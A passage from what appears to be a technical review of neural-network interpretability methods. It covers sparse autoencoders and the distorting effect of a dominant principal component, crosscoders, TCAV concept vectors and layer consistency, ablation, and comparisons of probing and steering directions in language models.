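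Massive activations cause this dominance, and PC1 mostly measures a vector's length. Probes that read only PC1 in GPT-2 averaged 38% accuracy on four text classification tasks. Probes on the full activation averaged 80%, as did probes on the activation with PC1 removed. The direction with the most variance was therefore almost useless for classifying the text.

Nearest-neighbour methods start from a single activation instead. The analyst finds the most similar activations in a stored collection and looks for what the inputs that produced them have in common. Repeating the search at several layers shows which inputs have similar activations at each layer. Deep k-nearest neighbours, which Papernot and McDaniel proposed in 2018, used this idea to check image classifiers. For each new image, it found the closest training images at every layer. If their labels differed from the classifier's answer,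 the training data gave that answer little support.

A dominant PC1 also distorts distances. The average squared distance between two randomly chosen activations is twice the total variance, so with $w_1 = 0.97$, PC1 contributes 97% of that average. The distance between two ordinary tokens may be unaffected, because the extreme values occur at only a few tokens. Excluding those tokens or removing PC1 before searching is still safer.

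### Sparse autoencoders

Principal components have another limitation, which is that there can be no more of them than the layer has dimensions. Many researchers think that networks represent far more concepts than that, with only a few active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for such a representation. In the notation of Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, it computes

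$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers into a much longer list $f$, most of whose entries are zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, usually scaled to length 1, is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $f$ is the feature's strength. The decoder adds up the active directions. Training minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ under a rule that keeps $f$ sparse:

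- ReLU with an L1 penalty adds a multiple of $\sum_j f_j$ to the loss. It tends to make all the strengths too small.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does this over a whole batch, so that $k$ is only an average.
- JumpReLU gives every feature its own threshold and sets any entry below it to zero.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation is (3, 4), and the encoder takes its dot product with each direction, which gives 3, 4 and 5. If all three features stay active, the decoder returns (6, 8), twice the original activation. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only the largest value, 5, and the decoder returns $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$.

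The first two features could also rebuild the activation, with strengths 3 and 4. An L1 penalty would still be lower for the third feature, because its strength of 5 is less than their total of 7. TopK with $k = 2$ treats the two solutions as equally good, because both are exact and use at most two features, and this is a real problem in middle layers.

SAEs reconstruct activations better than principal components. In a middle layer of GPT-2, Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance outside PC1 each method left unexplained. Using the same 64 principal components for every activation, in addition to PC1, left 54%. Picking the best 64 separately for each activation left 36%, and an SAE with 64 active features left 14%.

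### Choices before training

An SAE describes only the layer and site it was trained on, so the analyst has to choose both first, as with a probe. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer about three-quarters of the way through the model as the standard choice. Delisle and Tan trained their SAE on a layer halfway through, using five million tokens. It had four times as many features as the layer had dimensions, with 64 features active at a time.

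The size of the dictionary and the number of active features both affect the error. In GPT-2, doubling the dictionary from 3,072 features lowered the unexplained variance outside PC1 from 14.9% to 13.1%. Doubling the number of active features to 128 lowered it to 11.3%, but a person then has twice as many features to interpret per token.

Larger dictionaries also tend to split general features into specific ones. A feature for words that start with L may fail to respond to "lion" because a separate feature for "lion" responds instead. Someone who uses the general feature to detect words that start with L would then miss some of them.

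### Labelling a feature

A trained SAE gives each feature a direction but no description. Researchers usually collect texts in which the feature is strongly active and ask a language model what they have in common. Including weaker examples helps, because the strongest ones can be unrepresentative. Delisle and Tan gave the model up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the feature's activation range. A second model then used only the description to predict whether the feature was active in new texts.

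Across eight models, the average AUROC for randomly chosen features was between 0.70 and 0.83. It fell to between 0.64 and 0.71 when the inactive examples were texts that activated a feature with a similar direction. A typical label is therefore roughly right but doesn't distinguish the feature well from features with similar directions.

These labels also describe only when a feature is active. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) interpret features from the weights instead. They compare a feature's encoder vector with the token embeddings to see which input tokens activate it, and pass its decoder vector through the unembedding to see which output tokens it promotes. One feature at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "chilled". This method needs no texts and no second model, but it works only for features tied to particular tokens.

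### How features change with depth

A common summary is that features in early layers capture surface form, those in middle layers capture meaning, and those in late layers capture the upcoming output. The most detailed evidence comes from Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, but they examined only dense features (those active on more than 10% of tokens), and mainly in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers.

In the early layers, some dense features track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others separate nouns, verbs and other content words from function words. The middle layers contain features that seem to track the current subject of the text. One pair at layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another, so no fixed label would fit these features. At the last layer, some features promote tokens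 that begin with a particular letter. Of the 100 tokens that one such feature affected most, 98 began with R.

The directions these features span also change in stages. They are similar across the first five layers, form a different, stable set from about layer 10 to layer 22, and change again at the end. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, so their categories may not be typical even of dense features.

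Liu and Deng examined whole dictionaries and called a feature semantic if its ten top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early features respond to particular input tokens, but hardly any do after the first third of the network. Features that promote particular output tokens are almost absent at first and make up more than half of the dictionary at the last layer. The percentages depend on cut-offs chosen by hand, although moderate changes to them barely altered how the percentages change across layers.

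In Gemma 2, both measures are high at the two ends and low in the middle. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so an early feature that activates on "cold" also looks like one that predicts it. In both families, features tied to single tokens are more common in early and late layers than in middle ones. This fits the idea that middle layers handle more abstract content. However, the test for output tokens applies a logit lens to each feature, so it can miss middle-layer features that promote particular tokens.

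### Matching features between layers

Each SAE numbers its features arbitrarily, so feature 500 at one layer has no particular connection with feature 500 at the next. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, match them by direction. For a feature with decoder vector $u$, the match in another dictionary is the feature $k$ with the highest cosine similarity,

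$$s = \max_k \; u^\top d_k,$$

where all vectors have length 1. To find out where a feature came from, they compute $s$ for three dictionaries: one trained on the residual stream entering the block, one on the attention output and one on the MLP output.

| Similarity to the incoming stream | Similarity to the attention or MLP output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The feature already existed and passed through |
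| High | High | The block processed an existing feature |
| Low | High | The block created the feature |
| Low | Low | Similarity alone cannot explain the feature |

Repeating this from one layer to the next gives a flow graph that traces a feature through the network. Matching features in short steps works better than comparing distant layers directly, because a feature's direction can change gradually across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, many features in the first six layers had no active predecessor. The pattern then stabilized, and after layer 18 fewer new features appeared and most features came from the previous layer.

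Random directions are very unlikely to be highly similar. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given vector. But the dictionaries that Laptev and colleagues compared were not independent, because they came from Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) that it had used the same random seed for every SAE in that collection. SAEs that start from the same weights may divide neighbouring layers into similar features, even where different starting weights would have led to different ones.

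Laptev and colleagues found that cosine similarity predicts whether matched features are active at the same time, so the matches reflect something in the activations. They could still overestimate the proportion of features that persist across layers. Training each layer's dictionary with a different seed would test this.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for several layers at once. Lindsey and colleagues proposed the design in 2024. Each layer $l$ has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them share one list of feature strengths:

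$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)} x_l + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_l = W_{\text{dec}}^{(l)} f + b^{(l)}.$$

The loss sums the reconstruction errors for all the layers. Each feature has one decoder vector per layer, and the lengths of these vectors show where in the network the feature contributes. The same feature can have different directions at different layers.

A crosscoder's size grows with the number of layers it covers. For Llama-3.1-8B, a dictionary of 65,536 features needs about 537 million weights per layer, so a crosscoder for all 32 layers would have 17 billion, twice as many as the model itself. Shi, Li and colleagues also object that sharing one strength across layers makes it hard to adjust a feature at only one of them.

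Their alternative, RouteSAE, trains a single SAE and a small router that picks one layer for each input. On a model with 1 billion parameters, it found 22.5% more interpretable features than ordinary SAEs. It also found about 20 times as many as a crosscoder, but this is weak evidence that RouteSAE is better. They used their own implementation of the crosscoder and counted features with the same strength threshold for every method, and they acknowledge that this threshold may not suit crosscoders.

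A crosscoder's sparsity rule affects whether it finds features specific to one layer. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. With TopK, no feature belonged to only one layer. With a weak L1 penalty, 7% of features belonged only to layer 12 and 21% only to layer 16, but about 2,700 features were active at a time. A stronger penalty reduced the number of active features to 63 and the layer-specific share to about 1% in total. A claim that a feature "first appears" at some layer should therefore be checked under more than one sparsity rule.

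### When one direction holds most of the variance

Researchers usually judge an SAE by the share of variance it explains. Delisle and Tan show that in middle layers an SAE can score well on this measure and still fail badly, because it reconstructs PC1 and little else. PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance across these layers in the models they studied.

Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error. Split it into $e_1$, the part along PC1, and $e_\perp$, the part at right angles to it. Because the two parts are perpendicular,

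$$\|e\|^2 = \|e_1\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2.$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared error divided by the variance. If the total variance is $V$, then $w_1 V$ lies along PC1 and $(1 - w_1)V$ lies elsewhere. Averaging the equation above and dividing by $V$ gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_1 + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_\perp.$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and

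$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_\perp}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}.$$

For $w_1 = 0.97$, the factor is $1/0.03$, or about 33, so a dictionary that explains 99.5% of the total variance leaves about 17% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. In Delisle and Tan's measurements, the formula was accurate to within 0.2%.

| Model | Share of PC1 | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Top 50 features found in another run | The same, with PC1 removed before training |
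|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 26% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33% | 6% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 22% | 92% | 94.5% |

Qwen's dictionary ranks first of the four on the usual score, variance explained, at 99.96%, and Gemma's ranks last. On the variance outside PC1, Qwen's ranks last and Gemma's ranks second.

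#### Important features that do not recur

The last two columns of the table concern a second problem, which is that an SAE's most important features may not reappear when training is repeated with a different random seed. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set each feature to zero. They then trained more SAEs with different seeds and counted a feature as shared if another run contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 random features.

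The cause is TopK's indifference between exact solutions. Suppose that an activation has length $a$ and lies along PC1, with direction $v$. One feature pointing along $v$ can rebuild it. So can two features tilted by an angle $\theta$ to either side,

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. Each has strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, and their sideways parts cancel. A different seed can settle on a different $u$. For $\theta = 80°$, features from two such runs have a cosine of only 0.03 with each other, so they don't count as a match.

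This arrangement also makes the tilted features look important. At 80° each has a strength of $2.9a$. Removing one leaves a squared error of $8.3a^2$, because nothing cancels the other's sideways part, while removing both leaves only $a^2$. Real SAEs behave similarly. In four models, deleting just the part of a top feature outside PC1 caused 88% to 100% of the damage, even though it left the reconstruction of PC1 unchanged. These features, which Delisle and Tan call tiles, make up about 1% of a dictionary but fill the top of the ranking.

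Setting features to zero is part of the problem. When the researchers instead replaced a feature's strength with another of its own non-zero values, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any repair, compared with only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

#### Repairs

The main fix is to subtract PC1 from the activations, train the SAE on what remains, and add PC1 back to its output. In every affected model, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred. The error outside PC1 fell by a third in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction also did up to 44% less harm to its predictions. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK works too. In GPT-2, it raised the share of features that recurred from 6% to 95% with almost no change in error or sparsity.

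Someone using an existing SAE can, without changing its weights, rank only the features whose squared cosine with PC1 is below 0.01. This excluded less than 4% of the features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred.

Excluding the first token is simpler but less dependable. It reduced PC1's share from 97% to about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, which also has massive activations on later tokens. An SAE trained only on vectors of ordinary length fails on the long ones. In GPT-2, such an SAE did worse over all tokens than always predicting the mean.

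The problem mostly affects middle layers. At the final block of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features recur without any repair. The problem also occurs in the vision transformer DINOv2, where the error outside PC1 was 26 times the total. Many published SAEs avoid most of it by how they scale or filter activations, but there are exceptions. Gemma Scope's median factor is close to 1, but the factor is 1.6 at the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B. Calculating $w_1$ takes minutes and is worth doing before training an SAE or trusting its score.

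### Whether features are the model's own units

Removing PC1 fixes the top of the ranking but not the dictionary as a whole. In Delisle and Tan's TopK SAEs, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred, whether or not PC1 was removed. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the same MLP of Llama 3 8B with the same data, shared only 30% of their features. Their test was stricter, since it paired features one to one and required both the encoder and decoder vectors to match.

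The share of features found in only one run fell slowly as more runs were added. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each appeared in no other. Many of these had clear meanings, so any one dictionary misses meaningful features that another run would have found. The overlap between runs was fairly steady across the middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last one. It was also lower for larger dictionaries.

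Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the space rather than a list of the model's true units. Several findings complicate this. SAEs with an L1 penalty agree much more, sharing about 70% to 85% of their features in Delisle and Tan's tests. Gerasimov and colleagues, as cited by Delisle and Tan, found that individual features can differ while the subspaces they span largely recur. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features and retrained the SAE, almost no dense features appeared, so those features reflect something in the model's activations.

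Agreement between runs is not enough to show that features are real, because a method's constraints can force the same answer every time. With a very strong L1 penalty, 93% of features in Pythia-1.4B recurred, up from 62.5%, but only 8 were active at a time and more than half of the variance outside PC1 was unexplained. The evidence fits Paulo and Belrose's view better than the idea of a single correct dictionary, though some features, and many subspaces, may still belong to the model. A feature that recurs under several seeds and sparsity rules deserves more trust, but a feature's absence from one dictionary is only weak evidence that the layer lacks the concept.

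### Features and probes on labelled tasks

If features match the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few of them should need less data than an ordinary probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging logical entailment. They encoded the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder, chose the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five standard methods applied to the raw activation, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours.

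They tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods helps an analyst who chooses the best method on validation data. With plentiful data, the analyst would have chosen the SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes did not improve average performance with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts.

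SAE probes seemed to have an advantage when they could use features from every token instead of only the last. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that this advantage shrank when ordinary probes also used every token, through attention pooling. Gallifant and colleagues reported good classification results with SAE features in 2025, but compared them with a last-token baseline. The survey warns against attributing the whole disagreement between the studies to pooling, because they also used different features and classifiers.

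Delisle and Tan compared SAE features with full activations, using the same pooling for both. They averaged over tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy on four tasks. Accuracy was 58% with one SAE feature, 79% with 20, 83% with 100 and 86% with the full activation. A short list of features thus captures most, but not all, of what a linear probe can use. Removing PC1 before training changed the 20-feature results by less than a point on average in every model, so the faults that this removal repairs don't explain the gap between the features and the full activation.

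The remaining argument for SAE probes is that a person can read their inputs. On two tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by the relevance of their labels. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on the other. They also used features to find spurious patterns and wrong labels in the datasets, but simple methods without an SAE found similar problems.

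## Testing whether the network uses what was read

A probe shows that a property is available at a layer, but the rest of the network may not use it. In a standard language model, the full activation at any layer identifies the prompt, so it contains every property of the prompt, including those that don't affect the output. A linear probe can also succeed on an unused property if that property correlates with one the network uses. If every red shape in a classifier's training images is a triangle, a probe for "red" can beat chance by detecting triangles, whether or not colour affects the classifier's answer.

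To test whether a direction matters, an analyst has to see how the output changes when the activation changes along it. Sensitivity tests use the gradient to predict the effect of a tiny change. Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction, and steering adds to that component. All of these tests need a control, because changing an activation in almost any direction changes the output somewhat. The usual control is to repeat the test with changes of the same size in random directions.

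### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues proposed the best-known sensitivity test in 2017, for image classifiers. It starts with a probe direction called a concept activation vector (CAV). This is the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates a layer's activations for images of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations for random images.

Let $g_l$ be the first $l$ layers and $h_{l,k}$ the score that the remaining layers give to class $k$. The sensitivity of image $x$ to a CAV $v$ is the directional derivative

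$$S(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(g_l(x)) \cdot v.$$

The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images for which this derivative is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

Here is a score computed from five images in a layer with two dimensions, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ as the CAV for stripes and $u = (0.8, -0.6)$ as a random vector of the same length:

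| Zebra image | Gradient | Derivative along $v$ | Derivative along $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | (−3, 1) | −1.0 | −3.0 |

Three of the five derivatives along $v$ are positive, so the score is 0.6. The random vector also scores 0.6, so these images give no evidence that stripes matter. The score counts only the signs of the derivatives and ignores their sizes. The average derivative along $v$ is −0.06, so stripes slightly lower the zebra score on average, even though they raise it for most images.

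Comparing a concept with one random vector is not enough, so the standard procedure trains many CAVs on pairs of random image sets and tests whether the concept's scores differ from theirs. Using many random vectors matters most near the output. If a layer feeds directly into a linear output, the gradient is the same for every image, so any vector scores exactly 0 or 1, and half of all random vectors score 1.

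In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) describe an error that comparison with random vectors cannot detect. They trained classifiers on synthetic pictures of coloured, textured shapes, so they knew what each class depended on. One class was "striped triangles", and in one version of the data only triangles could be red. In that version, the CAVs for red, stripes and triangles all got high TCAV scores. But the model made no errors on the 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have relied on colour. Red scored high because its CAV pointed partly towards "triangle". When colour and shape were independent in the training data, only the CAVs for stripes and triangles scored high across several layers.

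They recommend checking the angles between the CAVs of related concepts. It also helps to check that a CAV can classify at all, because a TCAV score is weak evidence about a concept that the vector barely detects. In a skin cancer model, CAVs for medical concepts reached only 50% to 65% accuracy when the negative examples were random images. Using images labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%.

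### Why two layers can disagree

A TCAV score is also specific to one layer. In a ResNet-50, CAVs for stripes were over 96% accurate at every layer that Nicolson and colleagues tested. The scores at a late layer suggested that stripes make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, but those at earlier layers suggested no effect. In the synthetic data, the CAV for crosses seemed to raise the score of one class at one layer and lower it at the next.

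The team explains this with a property they call layer consistency. Let $f$ be the function that turns the activation at one layer into the activation at a later one. Two vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ at these layers are consistent if adding either has the same effect for every input:

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 \quad \text{for every activation } a.$$

This is a strong requirement. Pick any matrix $M$ with $Mv_1 = v_2$ and define $p(a) = f(a) - Ma$. Then

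$$p(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 - Ma - v_2 = p(a),$$

so $f$ must be a linear function plus one that repeats every time the activation moves by $v_1$. A trained network has no reason to repeat itself at intervals of exactly one CAV. Without such a coincidence, $f$ would have to respond to $v_1$ in the same way wherever it starts, and non-linear layers generally don't. For example, adding 2 to an input of −1 raises a ReLU's output by 1, while adding 2 to an input of 1 raises it by 2. No single $v_2$ matches both.

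Real networks are unlikely to be exactly consistent, so the size of the mismatch is more informative. For stripes in ResNet-50, the mismatch between CAVs at two neighbouring layers was smaller than for random vectors but larger than for the best $v_2$ found by gradient descent, which did not match perfectly either. CAVs from neighbouring layers are therefore related but not interchangeable. The team speculates that they represent different components of the same concept.

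The effect of $v_1$ may vary less between inputs across a single transformer block, because the residual stream copies $v_1$ forward unchanged and only the block's own response to it can differ. These experiments used convolutional networks, so they don't show how much that response usually varies.

Nicolson and colleagues measured how often layers give different results by checking whether each layer's score was above or below the average for random CAVs. Their index is 1 if all layers fall on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 on the synthetic data and 0.87 on ImageNet. An even split was rare, but at least a quarter of the layers fell on the minority side for 23% of concept-class pairs in the synthetic data and 14% in ImageNet. They advise computing CAVs at several layers, since the result from a single layer could be the opposite of the result from others.

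### Merging the layers

In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) treat the disagreement as a fault to remove. They compress each layer's CAV to a common size, train a small network to align the versions of one concept, and fuse the aligned versions into one global vector. A decoder for each layer then turns the global vector back into a direction at that layer, which they use to compute an ordinary TCAV score.

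The merged scores vary much less across layers. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the standard deviation for "striped" in the class "zebra" fell from 0.185 to 0.042, while the average fell from 0.78 to 0.70. For "dotted", the standard deviation fell from 0.218 to 0.019.

However, the fusion step trains directly for this outcome, because its loss includes the variance of the TCAV scores across layers, weighted three times as heavily as a term that keeps the vectors close to the originals. Lower variance shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the new scores describe the network better. If stripes affect the "tiger" score only through the late layers, a method that rewards equal scores will tend to hide this. A classifier might also treat dots and stripes alike in its early layers and separate them later, in which case a high early score for "dotted" would be correct.

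Merging makes the scores harder to manipulate. When He and colleagues altered the example images for "dotted" to resemble stripes at one layer, that layer's ordinary score rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the merged score rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Someone who needs one number per concept may want that protection, but should also report each layer's score. Showing that merging improves accuracy would require a network whose use of each concept is known, like those trained on the synthetic shapes.

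### Removing a direction

A derivative describes only tiny changes. If a ReLU is switched off, the gradient through it is zero, even if a larger push would switch it on. Ablation makes a change of realistic size. For a direction $w$ of length 1, it replaces the activation with

$$r' = r - (w^\top r - m)\,w,$$

where $m$ is either zero or the average of $w^\top r$ over many texts. The average is usually safer because zero may be a value that the later layers never encounter. LLaMA2-7B's massive activations are an extreme case, since setting them to zero ruined the model and setting them to their average did no harm.

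A random-direction control should change the activation as much as removing $w$ does. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vector's component along a random direction has on average 1/4,096 of the vector's squared length, or about 1/64 of its length. If the component along $w$ is a tenth of the activation's length, removing a random direction changes the activation only about a sixth as much as removing $w$. A fair control subtracts the same amount, $w^\top r - m$, along a random direction.

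The choice of $w$ also matters, because ablating a probe's direction can leave the property readable. In the two-dimensional example used earlier to compare probes, the class averages differ by (2, 1) and the variances within each class are 4 and 0.25. The Fisher discriminant points along (0.5, 4). Removing it reduces the distance between the class averages only from 2.24 to 1.86, and a new probe on what remains reaches an AUROC of 0.75. If the later layers use what remains, the output may hardly change. Removing the mean difference instead makes the class averages equal, and the AUROC falls to 0.5. However, the mean difference may contain other properties on which the two sets of texts differ, and ablating it removes part of those too.

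### Steering at a fixed side effect

Steering tests whether adding a direction changes the output. If it does, the later layers can respond to the direction, but they may not depend on it in ordinary runs. Ablation, which removes the direction, is the better test of whether they depend on it. The swap tests with the Jacobian lens combine the two methods by replacing one concept with another.

In November 2026 Sadeghi and Becker asked whether the direction that reads a property best also steers it best. They used the family $w_\lambda$, which moves from a covariance-adjusted discriminant towards the mean difference as $\lambda$ grows. They tried 13 values of $\lambda$ and the mean difference itself, at about 44% relative depth in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The steered activation was

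$$h' = h + a\,\|h\|\,w_\lambda,$$

where $a$ sets the strength as a share of the activation's length.

For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the difference between the log-likelihood of the true answer and that of the best false one. For sentiment, the prompt was the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones.

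Comparing directions at the same strength would be unfair, because some disturb the model more than others whatever the topic. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared them at the same side effect on neutral text:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\right).$$

Here $N$ is a set of 200 sentences from Wikipedia, and the divergence compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. For each model and property, they set $K$ to the divergence produced by steering with the mean difference at a strength of 0.1, or 0.01 in Gemma, whose activations have much larger norms. The resulting values of $K$ ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats. They measured each direction at six strengths and interpolated to find its effect at a divergence of $K$.

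The table gives the ranges of $\lambda$ whose results were within one standard error of the best. As before, $\tau$ is the average within-class variance per coordinate. The last two columns give the steering effect as a share of the mean difference's effect.

| Property | Model | Best for probing | Best for steering | Effect at $\lambda = \tau$ | Effect at $\lambda = 100\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
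| Truthfulness | LLaMA | $\tau$ to $3\tau$ | $316\tau$ | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | $\tau$ | $100\tau$ to $316\tau$ | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | $0.3\tau$ to $\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.76 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | $3\tau$ | $32\tau$ | 0.79 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | $\tau$ | $10\tau$ to $32\tau$ | 1.00 | 1.16 |

In all six rows, the best direction for steering is closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing is. For truthfulness, a probe near the best setting steers only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steers about as well as the mean difference, but a direction between them steers better than either. A direction can also steer while being nearly useless as a probe. In Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness has an AUROC of only 0.60 but moves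 the answer margin about as much as Qwen's does.

They then repeated the comparison at ten depths, with six directions instead of 14. The best range for steering lay further towards the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and property. The two ranges overlapped in four of those 59, so the evidence for a difference is clear in 55. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer at all. The 60 results come from three models and two datasets, so they are not independent, but they make it unlikely that the finding depends on one choice of layer.

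The separation also held when probing and steering used the same kind of text. In the four cases where rotation could reach the budget, it held when the activation was rotated instead of added to. The advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment was less robust. When the texts matched, it disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

#### What the random direction caught

These comparisons did not include a random direction, but a further experiment by Sadeghi and Becker did. They asked the models 4,000 factual questions, allowed them to answer "I don't know", and steered them along the mean difference in activations between questions they couldn't and could answer. Among wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when asked again, abstentions rose by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect raised them by 7, 9 and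 1 points, so most of the effect is specific to the mean-difference direction.

Some questions had a wrong first answer but a correct one among five further samples. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these first answers, while the random control direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. With only 33 to 71 such questions per model, there is no sign that the steering direction worked better than a random one, so these corrections are not evidence that the model retrieved a fact it knew. The correct and wrong answers were probably almost equally likely, so any small change could switch one to the other.

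### Why the best probe steers poorly

A direction that works well for a probe may work poorly for steering, because the probe only has to separate the classes and can use coordinates that contain no information about the property. Suppose one coordinate contains the property plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the noise, so the best probe is (1, −1). But the class averages differ only in the first coordinate, so the mean difference points along (1, 0). Steering with the probe's direction also lowers the second coordinate, which doesn't differ between the classes on average, and this may disturb other computations.

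Sadeghi and Becker give the general relation. If $\pi$ is the share of positive examples, the total covariance of the activations is $\Sigma_h = \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\Delta\mu\Delta\mu^\top$. Multiplying it by the Fisher discriminant $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$ gives

$$\Sigma_h \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \Delta\mu + \pi(1-\pi)\,(d')^2\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $d'$ is the discriminant's separation in standard deviations. The left side measures how each coordinate varies with the probe's score, and the right side is a multiple of the mean difference. So when the discriminant's score rises in real data, the activation moves on average along $\Delta\mu$, and not along the discriminant itself.

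This does not prove that the mean difference must steer better. If the later layers combined the coordinates exactly as the probe does, a push along the probe's direction would change their result most for its length. What the later layers respond to is an empirical question. To test the explanation, Sadeghi and Becker assumed that the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along $\Delta\mu$. At a fixed side effect, this predicts

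$$\frac{\text{effect of } w_\lambda}{\text{effect of } \Delta\mu} \approx \frac{a_\lambda}{a_{\Delta\mu}} \cos(w_\lambda, \Delta\mu),$$

where $a_\lambda$ and $a_{\Delta\mu}$ are the strengths that use up the budget. Near the best probe, the cosine is only 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allows a push just 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard.

The predicted curves correlate with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00 across the 14 directions and correctly locate the best steering range in every case. The predicted effect sizes are less accurate. For truthfulness at $\lambda = \tau$, the predicted effect is 0.33 in both Qwen and Gemma, but the measured effects are 0.25 in Qwen and 0.64 in Gemma. For sentiment, all three models respond more strongly than predicted. The part of the push at right angles to $\Delta\mu$ must therefore also have some effect.

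Moving directions between models gives further evidence that probes and steering vectors have different roles. If a matrix $M$ approximately maps model A's activations to model B's, a steering vector $\delta$ becomes $M\delta$, while a probe has to be multiplied by the transpose of the map from B back to A. Sadeghi and Becker moved Gemma's mean differences into two other models and found that they had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own vectors under the steering rule, but almost no effect under the probe rule.

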